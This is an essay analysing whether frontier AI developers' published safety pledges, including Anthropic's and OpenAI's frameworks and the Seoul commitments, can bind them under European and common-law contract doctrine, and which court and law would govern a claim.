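# Whether a published AI safety pledge can bind its maker under European civil law

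## What a safety pledge is, and why the law asks whether anyone accepted it

A safety policy is a document in which a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from those models. These risks include large-scale cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. Most safety policies contain safety pledges, which are public statements about the company's future conduct, such as a statement that it will not release a model until certain safeguards are in place. Joint declarations and press announcements can also contain them. Companies began to publish safety pledges before any statute required it. Whether a company that breaks a pledge has also broken a duty that a court will enforce depends on which country's law applies and what that law requires before a promise binds.

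METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, proposed such safety policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a policy. Nine of the policies state conditions under which the company would halt the deployment of a model. Eight state conditions for halting development, a more drastic promise because it would stop the company's research as well as its sales. All twelve policies also provide for their own revision.

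Anthropic's policy is the oldest. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the 2023 original as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, puts it more sharply, stating that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate mitigations in time. When Anthropic (2026) announced a substantially rewritten version in February 2026, it called the policy a "voluntary framework". Anthropic has since revised the policy again, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July.

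Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Promises to follow those additional practices raise the question of private law, since no regulator's rules require them. The promises can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyber capability. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September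 2025, and it added a new kind of capability level in April 2026.

### The Seoul commitments

The best-known joint declaration is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced it at the AI summit in Seoul on behalf of sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. The UK government's page of the same title (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) identifies them as Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

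AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies "undertake" to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments". They also undertake to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework is to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company will keep risks below them, and state what it will do if a model reaches one. In the strongest sentence, at the end of that list, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. But the opening paragraph says the companies' approaches "may evolve", in which case they will publish the change and their reasons for it.

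The word "voluntary" does not by itself settle whether the pledge is legally binding. Every contract is voluntary in the sense that nobody had to enter into it, and a person who volunteers a promise may still owe what he promised. The word can also mean that nobody may sue, and the setting favours that reading, because two governments announced the text, the British one files it under "Guidance", and it gives no named person a right to anything. However, the text also uses the verbs "undertake" and "commit", which are ordinary words for taking on an obligation. A court would have to read these words together with "voluntary", and on the text alone it seems more likely that the pledge creates no legal duty.

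The promise to publish a framework is at least easy to check. METR's list of December 2025 has twelve companies, all of them Seoul signatories. The other eight of the twenty signatories, including Mistral AI, were missing from it ten months after the French summit.

### Offer, acceptance, and a promise that needs neither

Suppose a developer writes on its website, "We will not release a model whose ability to attack hospitals and power grids exceeds our risk threshold." A year later, the developer finds in its own tests that a new model exceeds the threshold, but releases it anyway. Someone who had read the statement sues.

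The judge must first ask whether the developer performed a juridical act, which is an expression of will intended to produce legal effects. One person can perform a juridical act alone, as when a tenant gives notice, or several people can perform one together, as when they conclude a contract. If the developer was only describing its plans or taking on a moral commitment, it performed no juridical act and there is nothing to enforce.

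If the maker did want its pledge to have legal effects, the usual route would be a contract, which is formed by offer and acceptance. *Contract (Formation)* (Illmer 2012), an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, takes its definition of an offer from international model rules. Under that definition, an offer is a proposal intended to lead to a contract if the other side accepts, with terms definite enough to form one. Acceptance is unconditional assent to the offer.

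An offer can be made to the public at large. A proposal is such an offer if the proposer intended to let any reader conclude the contract by accepting. Courts judge that intention objectively, by how the proposal looks rather than by what the proposer privately had in mind. French law treats goods in a shop window as an offer to anyone who walks in, while German, Italian and English law normally treat them only as an invitation to the customer to make an offer.

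The website sentence fits this scheme badly. It proposes no deal and requires nothing of the reader, and it is hard to say what a reader would be agreeing to. Someone could write to the company, "I accept your pledge," but a court would still have to find that the sentence had invited such letters. Conduct can also count as acceptance, so a customer might argue that she accepted the pledge by subscribing to the company's service. She would then have to explain why subscribing meant accepting the pledge as well as the price list and terms of service. Silence is generally not acceptance, as Illmer notes.

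A unilateral undertaking would avoid these problems. It is a promise that binds its maker by the maker's will alone, without acceptance. French lawyers call it an *engagement unilatéral de volonté*. Where a legal system recognises it, the claimant need not show that anyone accepted the pledge, but she must still show that the developer intended to be legally bound.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like that of employees. He uses "unilaterally" in its everyday sense, to say that Anthropic acted without waiting for an industry-wide rule. Whether such a promise binds without acceptance depends on the governing law, not on the company's use of that word.

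### What a common-law court would do with the pledge

Common-law judges do not ordinarily enforce a promise merely because someone made it seriously. Under the doctrine of consideration, a promise binds as a contract only if something is given in exchange for it, unless the promisor makes it by deed, a document with special formal requirements. *Committing the English and the Continental Way* (Engel and Schmelzer, 2017) summarises the rule as requiring some commitment or action by the recipient, given "in consideration" of the promise.

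The exchange can be a token one. The encyclopedia entry *Promise, Unilateral* (Max-EuP 2012) describes the requirement as largely hollow today, since courts accept nominal consideration and treat two promises as consideration for each other. A developer that wanted to bind itself in England could easily do so by signing a deed, or by promising a charity the same thing in return for one pound. The developer in the example did neither and asked for nothing in return, so its pledge appears not to bind it. In a famous English case, however, a promise to the whole public was binding.

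During the influenza epidemic of 1889/90, Frederick Augustus Roe marketed a "carbolic smoke ball" in London and promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using it three times daily for a fortnight. A Mrs Carlill used the ball as prescribed, caught influenza, and sued. *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893) raised what Zimmermann, in *Understanding the law in a historical and comparative perspective*, calls a basic question of private law: does a promise of this kind bind at once, or only after acceptance? Mrs Carlill had never told the company that she accepted, but the Court of Appeal still found a contract. It treated the advertisement as an offer to the public and her use of the ball as both acceptance and consideration.

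Lawyers call the result a "unilateral contract", an unfortunate name because the court still required acceptance and found a way to satisfy that requirement. Max-EuP 2012 objects that this construction forces a one-sided act into a two-sided concept, since the supposed parties had never been in contact. The objection fairly describes what happened between Mrs Carlill and the company, but it does not make the case less useful to a claimant.

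*Carlill* helps only a claimant who did something that the promise called for. Mrs Carlill had used smoke balls for a fortnight. Someone who reads the developer's pledge has done nothing comparable, because the developer did not ask for any act in return for holding back the model. If the developer instead promises a sum of money to whoever finds a way round its safeguards, a researcher who finds one is in the same position as Mrs Carlill. If it writes, "Subscribe, and we promise you that we will never release a model above our threshold," a subscriber could reasonably argue that she paid partly in exchange for that promise. Real safety policies mostly describe what the company will do without asking for any act in return, and *Carlill* does not cover a pledge in that form.

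Promissory estoppel protects people who are harmed because they relied on a promise. Estoppel in general stops a person from going back on what he led another to believe. The older kind, equitable estoppel, concerns statements of fact. The American scholar Samuel Williston coined the term "promissory estoppel" for promises. *Promissory Estoppel* (Mattar, 1988) quotes his description of the situation, in which someone relies on a gratuitous promise and suffers detriment.

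In much of the United States, such reliance can be the basis for a claim. For example, a hospital group might read the developer's sentence, postpone an expensive upgrade of its computer defences because of it, and then lose its patient records to attackers who used the released model. The group has no contract, because it gave the developer nothing in return, but it can still argue that the pledge led it to delay the upgrade and that the delay caused the loss. The claim would be hard to win. The developer would answer that it was unreasonable to rely on a web page for a hospital's security, especially one whose terms allow for revision, and the group would also have to prove that the upgrade would have stopped the attack. A reader who felt reassured by the pledge but did nothing differently because of it has no claim.

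English law is less generous. It rejects promissory estoppel as a substitute for consideration, as Mattar discusses in part of his article. In England the doctrine works mainly as a defence against a promisor who tries to enforce a right he promised not to enforce. If a developer told security researchers that it would not sue them for testing its models in good faith, and then sued one, the researcher could plead estoppel. The hospital group could not use it to claim damages, and nobody could use it to stop the release.

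So the common assumption that "common law would not enforce it" is correct in England for the pledge as the developer wrote it. It is too broad for the United States, where the answer depends on whether a particular claimant acted differently because of the pledge and suffered a loss as a result.

### Do people feel bound without an exchange?

Consideration might have a justification outside legal doctrine if people take a promise more seriously when they get one in return. The common law would then be following ordinary morality. In a laboratory in Bonn, Engel and Schmelzer tested whether people do this, using 180 participants who were mostly students but included no law students.

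The researchers put the participants in pairs. One member of each pair would receive 1,200 tokens and could give any number of them to the other. The experimenters doubled the gift. Before anyone knew who would receive the tokens, each participant promised to give a certain amount. In the "Continental" version, the other person never learned of the promise. In "Common I", each participant learned the other's promise before deciding how much to give. In "Common II", participants could also make their promise depend on the size of the other's, which makes this version the closest to a bargain.

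Participants kept 71.21 per cent of their promises in the Continental version, 68.18 per cent in "Common I" and 64.58 per cent in "Common II", and the differences were not statistically significant. These results don't support the idea that exchange strengthens promises, which would predict the highest rate in "Common II". Two opposite effects seem to explain them. Participants who could bargain expected others to promise more, but they promised less themselves once the analysis allows for those expectations.

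The experiment is modest evidence against one defence of consideration. The researchers calculated that their sample could rule out a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so they may have missed a smaller one. The experiment is even weaker evidence about safety pledges, because the participants were individuals dividing small sums, not companies with shareholders and competitors. They knew that nobody could enforce their promises, and the researchers deliberately did not ask whether they felt legally bound. In the Continental version, the promise also stayed secret, whereas a safety pledge is meant to be public.

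The paper also starts from a widespread belief about civil law that needs correcting. Engel and Schmelzer write that on the European continent a mere promise in principle creates a legal obligation if the recipient had reason to think that the promisor meant to be legally bound. Max-EuP 2012 states nearly the opposite, that apart from Scots law and some Scandinavian systems, European laws do not recognise the one-sided promise as a source of obligation. Distinguishing exchange from acceptance resolves much of the conflict. Civil law does not require the promisor to receive anything in return, so a person can bind himself to look after a neighbour's goods for nothing, but the neighbour must normally agree. A claimant who moves her case from London to the continent therefore no longer has to show consideration, but she normally has to show acceptance.

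### How civil law came to require agreement

Roman law already tended to require acceptance. Its early model of a binding promise, the *stipulatio*, consisted of a formal question by the creditor and a matching answer by the debtor. Because the creditor had asked for the promise, his agreement was built in. An informal one-sided promise created no obligation, with one marginal exception, the *pollicitatio*, which was a promise to a municipality of some performance for the public benefit. The jurist Ulpian defined it as the promise of the offeror alone.

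The *pollicitatio* looks more like a safety pledge than anything else in Roman law. It too was a promise for the public good, and it bound the promisor even if nobody accepted it. But it was made to a particular city, while a sentence on a company website is not addressed to anyone in particular.

In the sixteenth century, Spanish theologians and jurists reopened, as a matter of conscience, the question of whether a promise binds without acceptance. They held that breaking a promise was a sin, and several of them, including Covarruvias, Soto and Molina, concluded that it does. Leonardus Lessius (1554–1623) disagreed. According to Zimmermann, he argued that a promisor agrees to be bound only on condition that the promise is accepted. Hugo Grotius adopted this view in his treatise on the law of war and peace, and it reached French and English law through his successors Pufendorf and Pothier.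 Grotius reasoned that a promise binds the promisor inwardly as soon as he makes it, but that another person acquires a right only if the promisor transfers the promise to him, much as one hands over a thing, and a transfer needs someone to receive it.

Lessius assumes that promisors usually want to be bound only if the other person accepts, which is plausible for private promises. A man who offers to lend his cart probably does not mean to be bound to a neighbour who has no use for it. The assumption is much weaker for a pledge to the whole public. A company that posts its safety policy on the internet expects no replies, so it is unlikely to make its commitment depend on receiving one. The better objection to enforcing the pledge is that the company may never have intended to owe anybody a legal duty, which has little to do with acceptance.

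The Bavarian code of 1756 and the Prussian code of 1794 made the requirement law, stating expressly that a one-sided promise does not bind. In the nineteenth century Friedrich Carl von Savigny and his followers went further than Grotius. They held that the obligation came from the union of two wills, and that the separate promises were only the means of reaching it. The German Civil Code (BGB) and the Swiss Code of Obligations adopted this idea of contract, as the Dutch code did later.

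The German code nearly made promises binding without acceptance. Heinrich Siegel had argued in 1873 that a promise should bind on its own, as a second source of obligations beside contract, and Franz Philipp von Kübel, who drafted the law of obligations for the new code, at first proposed this rule. He withdrew the proposal after discussions in the First Commission, which was preparing the code. His second draft made contract the sole basis of voluntary obligations, with a few exceptions, such as the promise of reward, a public promise to reward whoever performs a stated act. Philipp Heck attacked the code's restrictive approach in the 1920s. When the Dutch rewrote their code in the 1990s, they considered the binding one-sided promise but also rejected it.

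This history gives a claimant some support, because it shows that the acceptance requirement was a choice, which serious lawyers opposed at every stage, and that even the German code makes exceptions where the requirement would produce silly results. But the German drafters considered the general rule she needs and rejected it, so a judge would need a strong reason to bring it back by interpretation. Scholars have since been more receptive to that rule than legislators. The Principles of European Contract Law and the Draft Common Frame of Reference, two sets of model rules without the force of law, both accept a one-sided promise as binding if its maker intended a legal commitment. The survey in Max-EuP 2012 predates the French and Belgian reforms of the law of obligations, so its conclusions about those two countries need to be checked again.

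All of these rules were developed for other kinds of promises, such as gifts, rewards and a cure for influenza. An adviser should check the national case-law databases for whether a European court has already ruled on a frontier developer's safety policy before advising on a claim, because a judgment on a real policy would be a better guide than any of these analogies.

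## Finding the sentences that could bind, and the company that made them

A claimant suing on a safety policy has to point to a particular sentence in which the company promised to do or not do something, rather than rely on the policy as a whole. Such sentences make up a small part of these documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) runs to 21 pages and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to 20, and most of each document explains risks, defines capability levels and describes the company's internal procedures.

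### Reading a policy as a judge would

A judge reads a public statement as a reasonable member of its audience would understand it. An adviser can do the same in five steps.

1. Save the version that applied on the day of the alleged breach. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026.
2. Look at the verb. "We will" and "we commit" point to a promise, "we aim" to a goal, "we do" to present practice, and "we may" to a freedom that the company keeps for itself.
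3. Look for a condition, and for the person who decides whether it has come about.
4. Check the introduction, the definitions and the footnotes, because a few words there can weaken a strong sentence many pages away.
5. Ask to whom the company made the promise, and what evidence would show that the company broke it.

Each sentence then falls into one of five classes. In a firm undertaking, the company says it will do something definite, whatever happens. A conditional undertaking takes effect only if something else happens first. In a statement of intention, the company names a goal it will work towards, and in a description of present practice, it says what it does now. Reservations and disclaimers limit the other four, for example by leaving the company free to change its mind.

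Sorting a pledge's sentences only identifies those that could bind the company. A company can state a firm undertaking and still mean it as a moral commitment, and each national law has its own way of deciding whether the company intended to be legally bound. But a claimant who relies on a goal or a description will probably lose before the court considers intent.

### The most promising sentences

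The table lists the sentences that come closest to a promise in the two documents. A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic account of how dangerous its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. A non-disparagement clause forbids someone from criticising the company.

| Promise | Condition | To whom | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | None | The public | No new report on the website after six months |
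| Anthropic: about once a year, "we will commission a third-party review" of compliance with the policy's main procedures | None | Nobody in particular | Anthropic's contracts with reviewers, which it does not promise to publish |
| Anthropic: no non-disparagement clauses that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly | None | Employees, candidates and former employees | The person's own contract |
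| Anthropic: "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model and cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Nobody in particular | Internal records about the model, its safeguards and the competition |
| OpenAI: a model "is not deployed" without further safeguards | The remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Nobody in particular | The internal risk assessment and the release date |
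| OpenAI: a framework assessment "at least once every 12 months" | None | Nobody in particular | OpenAI's own files |
| OpenAI: publication of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | OpenAI materially changes the framework | The public | A comparison of saved copies with the published list of changes |

An outsider could most easily prove that the company broke its promises about paperwork, such as publishing a Risk Report on time. Keeping those promises does little for a hospital that fears a cyberattack. The hospital would care about the promises to delay a dangerous model or keep it off the market, but whether the company has broken those depends on facts that only the company knows.

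The promise about non-disparagement clauses is probably the strongest candidate for a binding promise in either document. Anthropic made it to an identifiable group about specific conduct, and a former employee can prove a breach by producing her own contract. She may also have accepted a job partly because of it. In the same part of the policy, Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report violations. These promises look more like terms of employment than pledges to the world, so a court would find them easier to enforce.

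Other kinds of breach are hard to prove from outside, as Anthropic's own record shows. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and listed several times it had not met "the full letter of its requirements". It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had also left basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities out of some tests, and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that none of this created more than minimal risk.

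An outsider could have discovered the three-day delay only by learning when the evaluations ended, and would have had almost no chance of discovering the rest. Even the deadline was arguable, since Anthropic called its definition of the interval ambiguous before clarifying it and lengthening the interval to six months. A claimant could use the company's admissions as evidence, but a company that expected lawsuits would presumably publish fewer of them.

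### When the company decides whether its own condition has come about

Anthropic's promise to delay development appears in an appendix on competitors and is much narrower than the pause promise in the 2023 policy. It applies only if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic defines a model as highly capable if Anthropic itself concludes that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, for example because the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The duty to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

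Anthropic also promises that if every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay its own work until it can. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that situation, although this is when a claimant would most want a firm promise.

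A condition that depends on the company's judgement can still have legal effect. Suppose Anthropic's researchers conclude in writing that a model has crossed the threshold, and its managers know that no competitor is close, but the company carries on as before. A court could find that the condition had been met on Anthropic's own view of the facts. Without such documents, the claimant would have to show that Anthropic did not honestly hold the view it stated, which is much harder than showing that the view was wrong.

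OpenAI wrote its deployment rule in the present tense, which raises a further difficulty. A model whose risks are too high "is not deployed" unless additional measures sufficiently reduce them. One can read this as a report of what OpenAI currently does. However, company manuals often state rules in the same way, and an employee who reads "staff do not accept gifts" understands that it applies tomorrow as well. The rule is better read as a conditional undertaking, but OpenAI would have a respectable argument that it only describes current practice.

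OpenAI also decides whether the risks are too high, using what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Under its separate Preparedness Framework, it exercises judgement even earlier, when deciding which capabilities count. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger meets five criteria, including that it is plausible, measurable and severe.

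Sometimes the company settles part of the dispute itself. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it now believed its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cyber capability. It said that a model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A claimant who relied on a promise triggered by that threshold would no longer have to prove that the model had reached it, but would still have to show that the safeguards were inadequate.

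OpenAI's declaration that a model is over a threshold is good evidence that the company's own rules for that level applied. It is weaker evidence that the model could do what the threshold describes, because OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

### Goals, present practice and reservations

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned improvements to its safeguards. It calls the goals in it "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so a claimant could hardly argue that they are binding. Anthropic also says it "will work toward a practice" of having outsiders review its Risk Reports in public. Despite the word "will", this is at most a promise to make an effort, which Anthropic would break only by doing next to nothing. A firmer rule requires at least one external reviewer to examine any report that covers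 a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

In a table of planned safeguards, Anthropic writes that it "will maintain or improve on" its current protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. In a footnote to that column, Anthropic describes it as an overview of commitments from elsewhere in the policy and from associated documents, and asks readers not to infer any additional plans. The introduction to the table names the Roadmap as one place where Anthropic sets out its plans more fully. Although the sentence reads like a firm and substantive undertaking, an adviser should trace it to its origin before relying on it, since it may only repeat a goal that Anthropic has expressly refused to treat as a hard commitment.

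A description of present practice gives a claimant little basis for holding a company to that practice in the future. OpenAI writes that it encrypts model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. If it stopped next year, the statement would still have been true when OpenAI published it. A claim that the statement was false from the start would be a complaint about a misleading statement and would need a different legal basis.

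Anthropic makes a stronger commitment about the safeguards it describes in Risk Reports. It promises either to keep its future practice consistent with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". This is a real promise, but Anthropic can weaken a safeguard without breaking that promise, as long as it reports the change.

The reservations "voluntary framework" and "living document" appear in Anthropic's opening paragraph and affect how everything after it reads. Anthropic also states that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. That helps the company on the recommendations, but a claimant can argue that if Anthropic took care to say what it could not commit to, a reader could reasonably conclude that it did commit to the rest. A claimant can argue similarly from older material on its website, where Anthropic introduced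 its 2024 plans for future safeguards as "non-binding descriptions", which could imply that its other statements were binding. Anthropic would probably answer that it was separating what its policy required from what it only planned, and that "binding" meant binding under the policy. The phrase alone would be a weak basis for a claim.

The same method applies to Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR's list did not include Mistral, so an adviser should first check the company's site for a more recent framework. If there is none, the claimant has only the Seoul commitments to work from.

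### What happened when researchers tried to score a set of pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Seven companies joined in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies.

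The researchers found that the commitments contained no "decidable criteria" for when a company had done enough, so they turned phrases from the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on societal risks, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, the researchers looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. When scorers disagreed, the team developed more specific criteria.

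The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60 per cent each. Companies did worst on protecting model weights against theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero does not prove a breach, because Wang and colleagues gave it whenever they found too little public evidence, even though only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it. Some of the companies also do little model development, so a promise to guard model weights fits them poorly. In court, the claimant normally has to prove the breach, so a company's silence, which lowered its score in this study, would hurt her case instead.

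The need for a rubric suggests that the 2023 commitments were too indefinite to make good legal promises. Judges are used to applying vague standards such as "reasonable care", and could give some content to a promise to protect children. But they have statutes, earlier cases and trade practice to help them apply familiar standards, and very little to help them decide whether a company has "empowered" a safety team. Vague wording is also evidence against an intention to be legally bound, since a company that expected to answer for a promise in court would normally specify what it had to do.

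The 2023 text also shows why an adviser should check a pledge's scope and duration. The July version covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Only the September wording covers a model that is better than the company's previous one but weaker than its rivals' models. The companies also said they intended to follow the commitments only until regulation on the same issues came into force.

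### The embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators a permanent place in the company. The pledge about evaluators is more concrete than most, because whether they are present is a matter of fact and they could testify about what Anthropic let them see.

Press reports differ on what access Anthropic promised outside evaluators. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes permanent access to the company's safety practices. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* describes employee-level access to the company's systems, with evaluators able to report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* describes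 access to relevant tools and internal risk-assessment processes. Letting an evaluator read the risk assessments but not examine a model in training would fulfil the pledge as one article describes it but not as another does. A claimant must therefore plead Amodei's own words, not the newspapers' summaries.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X, calling "committing to having independent evaluators with employee-like access" a great idea and adding, "we will do the same". The verb is as firm as any in the written policies, but the content comes entirely from Anthropic's pledge, and Altman gave no starting date, number of evaluators or method of choosing them. Prothom Alo reports that he promised more information soon, which OpenAI could use to argue that he had announced a plan whose terms were still open. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he agreed with Amodei, but agreeing with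 a proposal is not a promise to carry it out.

The White House Accord, which leading AI companies signed later that month, is legally unenforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding". His phrase is not a declaration by the companies and could not create or remove a legal duty of theirs, but it fits the character of the accord. A claimant who argued that the signatories meant to owe her a legal duty would have to explain why they chose an unenforceable instrument. The accord does not settle the status of other pledges, because a company that signs an unenforceable declaration can still make a binding promise on its own website.

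### Which company made the promise

A court can give judgment only against a legal person, and several companies in a group may share the name "Anthropic" or "OpenAI". A claimant who sues the wrong company loses, even if the pledge binds another company in the group.

Anthropic's policy identifies the company only as "Anthropic". Changes to the policy need the approval of the Board in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that takes part in the company's governance, so the company which that board directs probably made the promise. An adviser should confirm this from the website's legal notices and the company register, and ask Anthropic directly before filing a claim.

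OpenAI says that OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law. It says that OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the group's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice for such models. These statements assign duties owed to regulators, and it doesn't follow that either company made a promise to the public. On the page announcing the framework, OpenAI lists the author only as "OpenAI".

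Still, the claimant has a good argument that the Irish company adopted the framework as its own. Its directors oversee systemic risk under the framework for EU purposes, and OpenAI presents them with material changes. The argument is strongest for a promise not to deploy a model in Europe, which the Irish company should be able to keep by itself. It is weaker for a promise to stop training if another company in the group does the training. The Irish company's role under this framework also does not automatically extend to the promises in the Preparedness Framework.

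### When an executive makes the promise

A company acts through people, and it can in principle make a promise through a post or an interview. The claimant has to show that the speaker was speaking for the company at the time, and that the speaker either had authority to commit the company or was made by the company to appear to have it. A chief executive will usually meet the authority requirement, but an engineer who describes the company's plans on a podcast usually will not.

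Altman wrote "we" about something only OpenAI could do, so a reader would naturally take him to be speaking for the company. Amodei's case is slightly harder because, as Outlook India notes, he published the essay on his own website. Much of it gives his views on what governments and other companies should do, and those views commit nobody. But he also announced what Anthropic would do, and he wrote in a later essay that the company had "committed" to it. Anthropic would find it difficult to dismiss that part as a private opinion.

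Anthropic could object that an essay by its chief executive does not satisfy the policy's procedure for changes, which includes board approval and publication on the company's website. The essay therefore did not amend the policy, but it could still contain a separate promise. Anthropic has made safety pledges outside the policy before. When it launched its Claude Opus 4.5 model, it committed to writing reports on the risk of sabotage by more capable successors. In February 2026 it published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 and described this as "consistent with that commitment".

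An unscripted interview is weaker evidence than an essay or a post. Listeners expect a spoken answer to be less exact, and an executive who says "we'd never release that" may be expressing confidence more than accepting a duty. The claimant's case improves if the company later repeats the statement on its own site, because she can then rely on words the company had time to consider.

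## Which court can hear the claim, and which country's law decides it

If a claimant sues a company in Paris over a firm promise, the judge may have to apply Californian or Irish law, because a court with the power to hear a case must often decide it under another country's law. That could end the claim early. Ireland is a common-law country, so a judge applying Irish law would look for consideration, and the French doctrine of the unilateral undertaking would not apply.

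An adviser has to work out jurisdiction, a court's power to hear the case, separately from the governing law. EU regulations deal with both.

### Where the claimant can sue

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), which lawyers call Brussels Ia, sets the rules on jurisdiction. Under Article 4, a claimant can sue a company in the courts of the member state where it is domiciled. Under Article 63, a company is domiciled where it has its registered seat, central administration or principal place of business. Anyone can therefore sue Mistral AI in France, or a developer's Irish subsidiary in Ireland.

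A claimant who wants to sue in her own country needs an exception. In contract cases, Article 7(1) gives jurisdiction to the court for the place where the defendant had to perform the obligation. If the contract is for services, that is the place where the provider supplied them or should have supplied them. In tort cases, which concern wrongs such as negligence, Article 7(2) gives jurisdiction to the court for the place where the harmful event occurred or may occur.

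The contract exception is hard to apply to a promise not to release a model. In *Besix v WABAG* (2002), two companies had promised to bid for a construction project in Cameroon only with each other, and one accused the other of breaking the promise. The Court of Justice held that the exception did not apply, because a promise not to do something anywhere in the world has no single place of performance. The claimant therefore had to sue in the defendant's home courts. A pledge never to release a dangerous model also applies everywhere, so a claimant who relies on the pledge alone would probably have to sue there too. If the pledge were a term of a contract for services, the claimant could instead sue where the services were provided.

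If the defendant is domiciled outside the EU, Article 6 of Brussels Ia mostly leaves jurisdiction to the national law of the court. Some national rules favour claimants. Article 14 of the French Civil Code allows a French national to sue a foreign company in France even if the dispute has no other link with the country, and Brussels Ia gives foreigners domiciled in France the same right. In Germany, section 23 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows certain claims against a foreign defendant that has assets in the country, although the Federal Court of Justice also requires a sufficient connection between the dispute and Germany. An American parent company with no European seat can therefore sometimes be sued in the EU, but a judgment against it may be hard to enforce if its assets are in the United States.

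Consumers have the most favourable rules. Article 17 of Brussels Ia covers a person who made a contract for a purpose outside her trade or profession. It applies if the trader does business in her country or directs its business there, and the contract falls within that business. Under Article 18 she can then sue in the courts for the place where she lives, even if the trader is outside the EU. The trader's standard terms cannot take this right away in advance.

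A reader in Lyon is not a consumer in this sense merely because she can open a developer's website there. Under a joint declaration of the EU's Council and Commission, the site must invite people to conclude contracts at a distance, and someone must actually have concluded one. A paying subscriber meets that condition for her subscription. Someone who has only read the safety policy must argue that the pledge is itself a contract.

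### The prize-notification cases

For years, European mail-order companies wrote to consumers telling them they had won a large sum, hoping they would order something, and then refused to pay. Some countries responded by making such letters enforceable. An Austrian statute lets a consumer claim the prize if a business wrote to her personally and gave her the impression that she had won it, and section 661a of the German Civil Code has a similar rule. When consumers sued companies in other countries, the courts had to decide whether a claim based on a one-sided promise that the company never meant to keep was contractual.

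The Court of Justice gives "contract" a European meaning in jurisdiction cases, independent of national law. In *Handte* (1992), a French company sued the German manufacturer of equipment it had bought from somebody else. The Court held that the claim was not a contractual matter, because that requires an obligation one party has freely assumed towards another. The test does not include consideration or an exchange of promises, so a pledge could in principle satisfy it.

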